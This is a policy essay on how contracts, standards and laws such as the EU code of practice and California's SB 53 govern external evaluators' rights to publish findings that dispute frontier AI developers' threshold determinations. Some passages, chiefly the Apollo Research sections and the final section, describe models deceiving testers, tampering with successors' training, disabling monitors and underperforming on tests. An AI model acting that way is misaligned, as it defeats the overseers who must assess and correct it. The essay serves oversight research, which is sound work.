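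Gujarat adopted much of the package statewide in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plant nor the regulator chooses them. According to 3ie, which supported the study, auditors receive a set fee and academic experts recheck their work. The accuracy bonus does not appear in the published accounts of the new scheme, though it seems to have improved reporting in the experiment.

### How far does Gujarat resemble AI?

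The auditors in Gujarat often made up their readings. Nobody has shown that METR or Apollo has done anything similar, so the 80% improvement is no guide to how much AI evaluations would change. They are more likely to change in the same direction than by the same amount, and even the direction depends on conditions that AI mostly lacks.

Random assignment requires many auditors who can do the same work. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the sample. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI. Their organisations also specialise in different risks, such as biological risks at SecureBio and deception at Apollo. If only two organisations could judge whether a model had crossed a biological threshold, each would assess the same developer about half the time, so both would still have a reason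 to protect their relationship with it.

Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market have stronger reputations to defend, which should help keep their reports honest. They add that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight. They also think longer assignments may suit complex businesses, where an auditor needs time to learn how the client works. Embedded evaluators need that time too.

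The repeat checks are even harder to copy in AI evaluation. Two teams measuring the same pollutant at the same chimney should get similar readings, so a large and consistent gap is evidence of dishonesty. METR's time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously depending on how METR counted cheating, so a second team could honestly get a very different result. A bonus for agreement would then reward evaluators for copying the checkers' method. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the state of evaluation science.

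Some AI results are still easy to recheck. If an evaluator reports that a model broke into 14 of 20 test networks, a second team could pick four of the networks at random, run the same checkpoint several times on each, and read the original transcripts. This would catch invented results and careless scoring. It wouldn't settle whether breaking into 14 networks is enough to rate the model "High" in cybersecurity, and disputes about thresholds are often about that kind of question.

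The plants also could not refuse an audit without risking closure and the loss of their water and electricity, though about 30% failed to submit one in a given year. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues point out that AI developers take part voluntarily and have considerable leverage over the terms. Random assignment would protect an evaluator's income, but a developer assigned a strict evaluator could still limit its access by offering a weaker checkpoint or fewer documents.

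### Publication rights in clinical trials

Drug companies provide about 70% of the funding for clinical trials in the United States, partly through contracts with medical schools. The company owns the drug and has confidential information about it, and the researchers want to publish their findings. These contracts therefore have to cover many of the same issues as an AI evaluator's NDA.

In 2005 Michelle Mello and colleagues published a survey of the administrators who negotiate clinical trial contracts with industry sponsors at 107 American medical schools. California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research* reports that 93% would refuse a contract that kept researchers from publishing negative results. But many schools let sponsors influence publication in other ways, according to *Drug trial agreements called into question*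 (Croasdale, 2005): half would let the company draft the paper, 24% would let it insert its own statistical analyses, and 41% would let it forbid the researchers to share the data with outsiders after the trial. Trial contracts also commonly give the sponsor time to read a paper before submission, which can delay publication.

The survey is good evidence that an organisation can take a company's money and still refuse it a veto. It also suggests that banning vetoes is not enough. A developer that cannot block an evaluator's report might still shape the report's emphasis or remove the data behind it, as OpenAI was able to do in the Hugging Face inquiry. Contracts can also leave room for later conflict. In the survey, 17% of the schools had disputes with companies over access to data.

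But the administrators described what they would accept, and the survey did not measure whether stricter contracts changed published results. Bak-Coleman points to a Cochrane review of industry sponsorship, which found that trials funded by manufacturers reach favourable conclusions more often than other trials. The review compared trials by funder, not by contract terms, and manufacturers may also choose to test drugs that are more likely to succeed.

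Medical schools' contract terms varied considerably. According to Psychiatric News' *Varying Standards Characterize Industry-Academia Relationship*, Mello wanted the schools to share more information about their contracts so they could agree on standards. A school negotiating alone can't easily tell whether a clause is unusually harsh. AI evaluators have the same problem, and it is worse when their contract terms are confidential.

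In 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors introduced rules to give authors access to trial data and the freedom to publish. Researchers at Duke University then surveyed 108 medical schools about their contracts, according to Relias Media's *Duke: Industry-sponsored studies may be trouble*. Duke Health reported that, by the median school's account, only 1% of its agreements guaranteed authors independent access to all the data from multicentre trials. The figure was 50% when the school coordinated the trial. The survey ended in January 2002, when schools had had little time to respond to the rules, so it is a poor test of whether they worked.

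Most agreements gave researchers the data from their own site. The Duke team thought this was inadequate because someone who sees only one hospital's results can't check the conclusion of a twenty-hospital trial. An AI evaluator with only its own test results has a similar problem when the developer's conclusion also rests on internal tests.

Journal editors can enforce their rules because they can reject a paper, and drug companies want their trials in good journals. AI evaluators mostly publish on their own websites, where no editor can reject a report that favours the developer. Drug researchers also have more independent access to the evidence than most evaluators do. They treat the patients and take the measurements themselves, whereas an AI developer can switch off an evaluator's access to an unreleased model.

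### The DeWitt clause

Database companies went further and forbade customers to publish test results without permission. In 1982 the computer scientist David DeWitt tested several database systems, and Oracle's performed badly. DeWitt later told eWeek that Oracle's chief, Larry Ellison, phoned his department head and demanded that the university fire DeWitt. The university refused. Oracle then added what became known as a "DeWitt clause" to its licence, and most other vendors followed, according to Databricks (2021). One version of Oracle's licence bars customers from publishing "any results of benchmark tests" without Oracle's prior written consent.

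According to the software company Cube, people avoid publishing test results for products whose terms restrict publication, and some never run the tests because they couldn't publish them. Others hide which product they tested. A comment on Brent Ozar Unlimited's *The DeWitt Clause* quotes an author who compared several databases but converted the results into invented units so that readers couldn't tell which one was slower.

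This evidence is anecdotal, and some of it comes from vendors advertising their own openness. Tests that people decided not to run are also hard to count. But the wording closely resembles the OpenAI contract excerpt that requires written approval before publication. The anonymous results also resemble METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which avoided salient comparisons between companies.

Database vendors reasonably worry that a badly configured test will make a good product look slow. In *Transparency in benchmarking*, Dicken acknowledges that results depend on the workload, hardware and configuration, and explains why the database company PlanetScale nevertheless dropped its DeWitt clause. Databricks had done the same in 2021. AI developers can similarly complain that an evaluator used the wrong harness. Letting the developer reply, or correct the setup before publication, would deal with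 this without giving it a veto.

The analogy between database customers and AI evaluators works better for publication than for testing. A database customer who can't publish may have little reason to run a comparison. An AI evaluator can still do some good by reporting privately to the developer, so a gag clause is less likely to prevent the test. But the customer already has the software and can keep using it after a dispute, while an evaluator of an unreleased model needs the developer's help both to test and to publish.

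### Should developers pay into a common fund?

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that frontier developers pay into a fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay their assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. If five companies joined, the fund would have $50 million to $250 million, probably enough to support several organisations of METR's size.

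The plan copies Gujarat's central pool and takes the choice of auditor away from the company, but it leaves out much of the rest of the Gujarat design.

| Gujarat experiment | Proposed AI Assessment Fund |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | The fund selects assessors, with no random draw |
| Flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the work | Payment from a central pool, with no set fee |
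| Unannounced repeat checks on 20% of readings | No random repeat checks, though it endorses the "four-eyes principle" (a second person reviews the work) |
| Bonus for accuracy in the second year | None |
| Plants legally required to submit an audit | Depends on companies agreeing to join |
| Regulator could fine or close a plant | Sanctions for companies that retaliate against assessors, but none for a bad result |

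Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating assessors after a set period and giving them a protected channel for reporting interference. Both measures are sensible, but Gujarat's old system also limited how long an auditor could stay with a plant, and auditors still misreported.

With so few evaluators, it may be reasonable for the fund to choose them instead of drawing them at random, but then its governance becomes crucial. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, convene the founding members and provide the first money. The nonprofit would take input from industry and civil society, and the fund would approve evaluation methods. A company that can't choose its assessor might still influence the list of approved assessors or the tests they use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes a stricter division, in which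 developers fund shared testing infrastructure but only non-industry money pays for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean.

A common fund would not change an evaluator's NDA unless it also negotiated the contract. Negotiating contracts could be the fund's most useful function, because a small evaluator that objects to a developer's veto over findings may lose the engagement to a less demanding competitor. The fund could offer every developer the same contract, with no right to block findings, and refuse to send evaluators to any company that insisted on that right. Developers could still leave the fund, but their departure would be public if the fund listed its members.

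The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to accredit auditors and assign them to companies. An opt-in fee would fund the system. Voluntary membership is a weakness here too, because the companies most worried about an honest assessment have the least reason to opt in.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) comes closer to Gujarat's repeat checks. It argues that no healthy market of independent verifiers exists yet, so government examiners should conduct all the examinations at first. If a market develops, two verifiers would eventually examine each area of risk at a company, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. The government would also keep conducting some examinations itself. If developers' chosen verifiers were regularly more lenient, officials could see the pattern,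 although differences in method would make it harder to interpret than in Gujarat.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, because there are only about five frontier labs, government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. The Federation of American Scientists is warier because it expects partisan influence over American agencies to grow. Letting the government choose the evaluator instead of the developer would remove one conflict of interest, but could introduce another if officials wanted to favour or punish a particular company.

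Insurers might choose evaluators too. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for mandatory liability insurance, so that an insurer would lose its own money if it underestimated a developer's risks. The insurer would then want accurate reports even when the developer didn't. Brundage and colleagues find the idea promising but recommend no particular payment model because there is so little evidence. The insurer's incentive is also weakest for the most extreme risks, because once a loss is large enough to bankrupt the insurer, a larger one costs it nothing more.

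## What do laws and published standards require of these terms?

Developers and evaluators can still agree to almost any terms. Evaluators and researchers have published standards that would give evaluators control of their reports, but developers don't have to follow them. California and New York mainly require developers to disclose how extensively they used outside evaluators. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to providing a right to publish, because it limits how long a developer may delay publication of findings about a model it has already released.

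### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard and letter

Evaluators judge their own compliance with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's set of minimum conditions, by filling in its checklist for each assessment, as METR did for its *Frontier Risk Report*. Transluce's *Governance* gives the standard's date as December 4, 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors.

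AEF-1 has a clause on control, quoted by Bak-Coleman, that requires the evaluator to confirm that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". It also requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages without addressing the large literature on conflicts of interest, while the medical journal editors' policy takes about one page. He also thinks it is too lenient about conflicts involving family, friends and colleagues, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

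His most serious objection is that AEF-1 can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. The standard is hard to blame for this, because evaluators wrote it for themselves and only a developer can promise another invitation.

In its open letter of September 18, 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum demands that developers let evaluators who work inside a company keep "full editorial control" and release their findings and evidence to the public. Developers could request redactions only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, security, public safety, privacy or customers' information. They should also let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from those of other evaluators and the company's own employees. An evaluator with these terms could publish its disagreement with a threshold determination.

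It is less certain whether the evaluator could publish its reasons, because the letter doesn't specify who decides whether an intellectual property interest is "critical". A developer could probably still argue, as Anthropic did over METR's study of AI-driven research, that the evidence would help its competitors.

Under the letter, evaluators may charge fees as long as no payment depends on what they find, but they should not have "other significant commercial business" with the developers they work inside. Apollo Research could fail to meet this condition if developers buy its monitoring tools. The signatories also want funding arrangements that would let an evaluator stay in business after a harsh report, and reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits.

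None of this binds developers. The letter's supporters, including Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, signed in a personal capacity. A month later, METR published a review that Anthropic could have vetoed under terms agreed earlier. Evaluators can publicly endorse a minimum condition and still have to accept less from the company they want to examine.

### Apollo's case against testing only the final checkpoint

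Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even excellent terms for testing a finished model would be inadequate. Some of the worst harms could happen while a developer is using a model internally, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment and what staff do when they see something worrying. An evaluator can't learn these things by prompting the model. Models may also recognise when they are being tested.

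Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to assess training runs, including intermediate checkpoints, training tasks and rewards, fine-tuning data, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Suppose an early checkpoint deceives its testers, and the developer then trains it until the deception disappears from the tests. An evaluator who has only the final checkpoint sees a clean result. That result is much weaker evidence that the tendency is gone if the developer trained on those same tests, and the evaluator needs the training records to check. Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in developers accepting the argument, but its experience with the early version of Claude Opus 4 shows that the problem is real.

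Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make with confidence. "Subversion" here means a model undermining the mechanisms its developers use to align or control it or its successors.

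1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke the model suggest that it has no propensity for subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

This format could make open disagreement more common, because some of these claims are much easier to refute than a general conclusion that risk is low. A single confirmed transcript of a model trying to disable its monitor would refute the third claim. The first is harder to refute, because evaluators might disagree about what a given reward encourages.

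Apollo's claims are about scheming, so they wouldn't help an evaluator who thinks a model has reached OpenAI's High threshold in biology. But a developer could similarly break down its determination of whether a model has reached that threshold into claims about which tasks the model failed and how hard the developer's staff tried to get it to succeed.

Apollo Research calls its principles a minimal starting point and hopes that developers will adopt them. For its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo already has what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it explain the limits of its work. If OpenAI withholds some training data, Apollo can presumably tell the public that it lacked that data. This is a weaker right than being able to publish its conclusions from the data it did see. The pilot also has "scoped rules of access", which are more limited than the employee-equivalent access Apollo had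 called for seven weeks earlier.

### METR's proposal to developers

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes how developers could work with METR to produce and share evidence on three subjects. The first is alignment, where METR would analyse a company's internal incidents and examine whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse problems. The second is control, or whether the company's AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. The third is how much AI is accelerating the company's own research.

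METR's "approach to working with AI companies" contains its current principles for these engagements. But METR cannot impose them on a company that has no duty to give it access, and its agreements in 2026 differed widely.

### What developers have written

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices at the industry body's member companies. Its executive summary gives internal teams the main job of assessing what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate. Outsiders can support either stage "where appropriate". The purposes it lists for outside assessments are to confirm or build confidence in safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement the company's expertise.

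Building confidence in a claim is a very different aim from Apollo's "verify or falsify", and a company that commissions an outsider to do it has less reason to plan for the outsider rejecting the claim. The report also leaves each company to judge when an outside assessment is appropriate. It describes members' practices but doesn't bind them, so an evaluator could not rely on it for the right to publish anything.

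OpenAI's guidance of May 2026 is mostly about how to design a valid test. In it, OpenAI recommends that evaluators state what claim their test setup can support. Good evaluators should do this anyway, and a critical finding is harder to dismiss if its scope is exact. A developer has less room to object to "The model broke into 14 of 20 networks without safeguards, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt" than to "the model is dangerous". A developer could also use the guidance to attack an unwelcome result, since almost any difficult evaluation departs from best practice somewhere. Like the Frontier Model Forum's report, the guidance is advice, and OpenAI's evaluators get their publication rights from their contracts.

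### Assurance levels and audit cards

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, defines four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes Level 1 as roughly current practice, with limited third-party testing and restricted access to the model. Level 4 would provide "treaty-grade" assurance, strong enough for governments that don't trust one another, and would require the auditor to be able to catch a company actively trying to deceive it.

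The levels help readers judge the claims of companies that advertise any outside test as proof of safety. A Level 1 evaluation, for example, can't be expected to uncover a lie. But a high level of confidence in an audit does not mean the auditor is free to publish it. An auditor could work at Level 4, with continuous access to everything, and still report only to the company's board, so the public would learn nothing.

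Brundage's new institute, AVERI, promotes this kind of audit. It has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of leading AI companies, whom Brundage welcomes as people "who know where the bodies are buried". METR broadly agrees with AVERI about the value of independence, but it refuses such donations.

*Audit Cards* is less ambitious and would be easy to adopt. It gives evaluators a template with six kinds of context: the auditor's identity, the scope of the evaluation, its methodology, the resources and access available, the integrity of the process, and how the work was reviewed. Evaluators would also explain their choices and state their assumptions and the evaluation's limitations. They could put this in a separate card or an existing report, and a developer could include it in its system card.

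An audit card would let readers see that a developer could have vetoed a report, though it wouldn't prevent a veto. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the entry on review would include OpenAI's right of approval, which METR disclosed without a card. Developers whose contracts make the terms confidential would have to change that clause before their evaluators could fill in a card honestly.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post from ISED, also proposes general reporting principles for third-party evaluators, developers, government bodies and independent researchers. Common reporting practices would make evaluations easier to compare, but neither this post nor the audit-card proposal requires anyone to disclose anything.

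### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that includes the most capable models. The Act lets them do this internally. The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is stricter but voluntary. A developer that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on evaluators, and Meta refused to sign.

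Signatories must appoint qualified independent external evaluators before release, with two main exceptions. They don't need one if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the process, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. They must give evaluators adequate access, information and time. Signatories then include any available evaluators' reports in their own report to the EU's AI Office, subject to confidentiality obligations, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

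That last provision is subject to the confidentiality obligations, so an evaluator whose NDA covers every result from an unreleased model has little control over publication. The developer's report goes to the regulator, and the code requires the developer to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

The rules for models already on the market are much stronger. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, its chain of thought if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The "similarly safe or safer" exception applies here too. Signatories may not take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions. For example, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the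 service or misuse customers' data, and they must follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure can't let the company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. For example, if an evaluator concludes that a released model is past the company's biological threshold and sends the company its draft, the company would have about six weeks to fix the problem or prepare a reply. After that, the evaluator could publish without the company's consent.

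This is the best protection for public disagreement in any of the documents discussed here, but it has gaps. A developer could invoke the exception for the findings that matter most, since a detailed report on biological or cyber capability may well help attackers. The protection doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It is also unclear how the 30-day limit would apply to internal documents that an evaluator received under an NDA. The code is a commitment to the regulator, so if a developer broke it, an evaluator could complain to the AI Office but would have no obvious way to enforce it directly.

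Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that some people think the Act and the code together imply a need for what are essentially independent auditors. This is a fair reading of the code, but the Act's wording leaves developers of general-purpose models more choice. What makes an evaluator "independent" is also open to interpretation. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says the AI Office has held a workshop on that question.

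### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is binding but requires much less. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well its safeguards work. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publicly summarize its risk assessments and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

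A developer could satisfy this last requirement with a sentence like "METR tested the model for ten business days." SB 53 does not require the developer to use an outside evaluator, describe the contract, or include the evaluator's conclusions. A developer that used no evaluator would have to disclose that, which creates some pressure to use one. But a developer that received a critical private report could disclose the evaluator's involvement and leave out the criticism.

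The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. This might apply to a company that announced outside testing had confirmed its threshold determination when the evaluator had rejected it. The ban would be much less useful against selective quotation, particularly because the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, but only California's attorney general can bring a case, and that office might never see the evaluator's private report.

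New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The state then amended it to follow California's law closely, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to disclose how they use third parties but does not give those third parties a right to publish. The disclosures under both laws therefore provide information about whether an evaluation happened. This would make it somewhat riskier for a developer to drop an evaluator silently, because a company that had to describe the extent of outside involvement in a release could not easily omit an evaluator that had started work. However, the wording is loose enough that a company might mention only "several external evaluators."

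### Do whistleblower laws protect outside evaluators?

An evaluator who cannot publish might still be able to warn the authorities. SB 53 protects employees who do this, and bars developers from using contracts to silence them, but only if the employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. METR's staff do that kind of work at Anthropic, but METR employs them. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who assess such risks.

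New York's general whistleblower law is broader in one respect, because it covers individuals who work as independent contractors. A self-employed biologist whom a developer hires to test a model might qualify. The law excludes contractors who are themselves employers, and it isn't written for the staff of a separate nonprofit. Both states' laws protect reports to authorities or people inside the company. Those reports may prompt an investigation, but the public doesn't learn from them that an evaluator disagrees.

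European law offers more protection. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including self-employed people and contractors' staff, and an NDA cannot remove this protection. In limited circumstances it also covers going public, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. However, the person has to be reporting a breach of the law, and a developer that honestly misjudges its own threshold may not have committed one. It is also uncertain how much the directive would help an American evaluator of an American company's model.

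Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reports that experts at a workshop held with Stanford and MIT called for legal protections designed for third-party evaluators. These would help independent researchers who risk losing their accounts or being sued for testing public models. Evaluators of unreleased models would need further protection, because a developer can punish them by not renewing their access.

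The table compares the most detailed voluntary proposal with the EU code and the California law.

| Term | AI Evaluator Forum's letter | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow it? | Nobody | Developers that signed | Large frontier developers |
| Payment | Never contingent on findings; no other significant business with the developer | Free access to released models for some evaluators | No rule |
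| Publication | Full editorial control, with limited redactions | For released models, normally no delay beyond 30 business days | No right for evaluators |
| Access | Equivalent to highly privileged employees | Adequate access, information and time | No rule |
| Retaliation | Protection from lawsuits and loss of funding | No legal or technical retaliation against evaluators of released models | Protects some employees only |
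| Disclosure of terms | Evaluators may describe their access and the broader terms | Developer explains its choice of evaluator to the AI Office | Extent of third-party involvement |
| Could an evaluator publish its disagreement? | Yes, if a developer agreed to the terms | Often yes after release, doubtful before | Only if its contract allows it |

### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Leaders of several frontier companies called in September 2026 for embedded evaluators, and a White House accord that autumn added a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such pledges depend heavily on what counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors and sees a "giant loophole" in the accord's approach to independent assessments. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who qualifies, but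 the question is still a good one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei went beyond voluntary pledges and outlined a law that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators inside the company. This would change the bargaining position seen throughout METR's work, because developers could no longer threaten to refuse every evaluator. A developer free to choose its evaluator could still prefer a lenient one.

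Amodei's outline is one of many proposals. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and ideas from industry. Amodei's outline binds nobody unless Congress enacts it, and a duty to host evaluators would not by itself let them publish. His earlier proposal to protect unfavourable findings from redaction would help considerably if legislators wrote it into the law and let someone other than the developer settle disputes.

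*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* identifies seven design questions that a phrase like "evaluators inside labs" leaves undecided: scope, how evaluators gather information, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the alignment of the models. Escalation means deciding in advance whom an evaluator can alert, and how, if it finds something serious. An evaluator with a clear route to the board or a regulator could act on an urgent finding without waiting for its next public report.

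David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that a leading company wants rules that suit it and burden its rivals. It has some merit, because Anthropic already hosts METR and could comply more easily than a company starting from nothing. But it applies mainly to the burden of complying. A right for evaluators to publish unfavourable findings would expose Anthropic as much as any other company, and its rivals could read the results.

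Evaluators, by contrast, worry that companies will adopt embedded evaluation in name only. Apollo warned in its September principles that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. The signatories of the Forum's letter also want embedded evaluation to complement, not replace, wider transparency and access for independent researchers. A law that required evaluators inside labs but let the developer set the terms of the NDA would be open to both objections.

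## Which terms would let an evaluator contradict a developer's threshold determination?

Existing laws give evaluators of unreleased models no clear right to publish, so an evaluator that might need to contradict a developer has to secure that right in its contract before it starts work. One clause is rarely enough, because a developer that can't veto a report may still be able to remove the evidence, delay publication or end the engagement.

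In a hypothetical dispute, a developer's safety framework rates a model High in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can break into more than half of the well-defended company networks it attacks. The developer's staff test an unreleased model on 20 simulated networks. It breaks into five, so the developer determines that it is below High. An outside evaluator then tests the same model, without safeguards, on 20 networks of the same kind, allowing ten times as many tokens per attempt. The model breaks into 14. The evaluator concludes with 80% confidence that the model is above the threshold, and sends the developer a draft report 15 business days before the planned release.

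### Rejecting the text

If the contract requires the developer to approve the evaluator's draft, the developer can block publication by refusing. The contract should instead let the evaluator publish, without permission, whether it agrees with the determination, how confident it is and its main reasons. It should also state that none of this is confidential information. Otherwise the definition of "confidential" could override this right to publish, as it could under OpenAI's contract excerpts.

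Publishing a confidence level reduces arguments over tone, because "Above High, 80% confidence" leaves less to negotiate than a choice between "has reached" and "may have reached". It also lets an evaluator express moderate doubts. For example, readers could learn that the evaluator is only 50% confident in a determination that the developer has presented as settled.

The evaluator may be wrong. If the model's true success rate on such networks were exactly 50%, just short of the threshold, it would break into 14 or more of 20 about 6% of the time. Simulated networks may also be easier targets than real ones, which have staff watching for intruders. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has said the science is too immature for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. A false alarm could cost the developer weeks of sales and make the public less likely to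 believe the next warning.

The developer's tests rely on the same immature science as the evaluator's, and a determination of "below High" is closer to a safety certificate than the evaluator's dissent is. The evaluator only has to show that the determination is doubtful. The contract can reduce the damage from mistakes by giving the developer a fixed period to correct factual errors and the right to publish a reply alongside the report. Brundage and colleagues similarly want companies to have structured opportunities to correct errors without unduly influencing the conclusions.

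The two sides could also collect more evidence. If the model broke into 14 of another 20 networks, for a total of 28 out of 40, a model with a true success rate of 50% would have less than a 1% chance of doing at least that well. Even the developers' own Frontier Model Forum considers it helpful for outsiders to repeat the relevant tests when a developer reports that a model is just below a dangerous threshold.

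The developer and the evaluator may disagree about whether the evaluator's token budget was reasonable. The developer may think, for example, that no criminal would spend that much on an attack. More runs wouldn't settle this, but common methods would narrow such disputes. A network of government AI institutes has completed its first guidance on best practice, which UK AISI expects to make evaluations easier to compare. Until such methods are well established, both sides should publish their reasons so that readers can judge.

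### Redacting the evidence

Next, the developer lets the evaluator publish its conclusion but removes the score, the token budget and the account of how the model broke in, citing security and commercial sensitivity.

To prevent this, the contract can name core evidence that the developer may not redact for any reason. In this case, that evidence would be the score, the number of networks, the token budget, the definition of a successful break-in and whether the safeguards were on. A developer would find it awkward to call this unreasonable. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists similar items among what frontier assessments increasingly need to disclose, including the system tested, its tools and harness, the resources available and the checks on the results.

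For everything else, the contract should list the only reasons the developer may redact text. Amodei's proposed list would be a good start if it covered specific trade secrets instead of anything commercially sensitive. In the hypothetical case, the developer could properly remove the account of how the model broke in.

The report should describe each removal where it occurs. Wijk and colleagues did this in the Hugging Face investigation, using wording they had agreed with OpenAI. A developer that must agree to the wording can stall, so the contract could let the evaluator write its own neutral description if the two sides haven't agreed within two days.

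The developer and evaluator will sometimes disagree about whether a listed reason for withholding a passage applies. A neutral party, chosen by both before the work begins and bound by the same NDA, could read the passage and decide within five business days. Until then, the evaluator could publish the report without the disputed passage. This favours the developer, with good reason, because the evaluator can add a passage later but can't undo the publication of a secret. The neutral party should not decide whether the model reaches the High threshold, because it would have neither side's expertise and its ruling would become a new way to block the evaluator's conclusion.

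Much of the security risk that developers may cite against strong publication rights arises before publication, when outsiders get access to the model. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to show that they can handle privileged access before they receive it. After incidents during outside cyber evaluations of its models, OpenAI announced a review of its approach to third-party testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards and when a test must stop. Evaluators also take their own precautions, such as METR's use of codenames and restricted access.

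These measures are compatible with a right to publish. A score of 14 out of 20 gives an attacker almost no practical help. Attackers may learn from it that the model is worth misusing, but they can usually also learn that from the developer's launch announcement.

The forum's advice to share only the minimum information necessary is harder to reconcile with an independent check, because the developer may decide that documents that weaken its case are unnecessary. The contract should therefore list the documents the evaluator will see. In the invented case, the list would include transcripts of the developer's 20 attempts, which might show that the model ran out of tokens just before it would have succeeded.

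### Delaying past release

The developer could also delay the report by asking questions until the model is on sale. The contract should allow one comment period of, say, ten business days, and treat silence after that as no objection. In the example, that period would end a week before release. Even a 30-business-day limit, which the EU code sets for findings about released models, would let the developer hold the report until three weeks after launch.

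If the evaluator finishes its draft only three days before release, the developer can fairly object that it can't check a long report in time. The evaluator could then publish a short statement on release day, giving its conclusion, its confidence and the core evidence, and publish the full report after the ten-day review period. The developer would also have to give notice if it brought the release forward.

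Some findings are too urgent to hold for even ten days. If the contract let the evaluator inform regulators at any time and show them the unredacted evidence, the evaluator could warn someone able to act before release. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving full reports to company boards and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Even with this permission, the evaluator would still need the right to publish.

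### Disputing the version

The developer might then say that the evaluator tested an old checkpoint and that the finished model is different. This may well be true.

The contract should identify the tested version by a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files change. An evaluator that uses the model through an interface can't compute the fingerprint, so a named employee of the developer would have to confirm in writing that the interface served that version, or the neutral party could check.

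The developer should also have to report later changes and let the evaluator repeat its main tests on the release version. Repeating the tests would be much quicker than designing them. If the release version broke into 13 of the 20 networks, the developer's objection would fail. If it broke into four, the evaluator would have to limit its conclusion to the earlier checkpoint and try to find out what had changed. The model might have learned to do badly on cyber tests, and checking for that could require the access to training records that Apollo Research wants.

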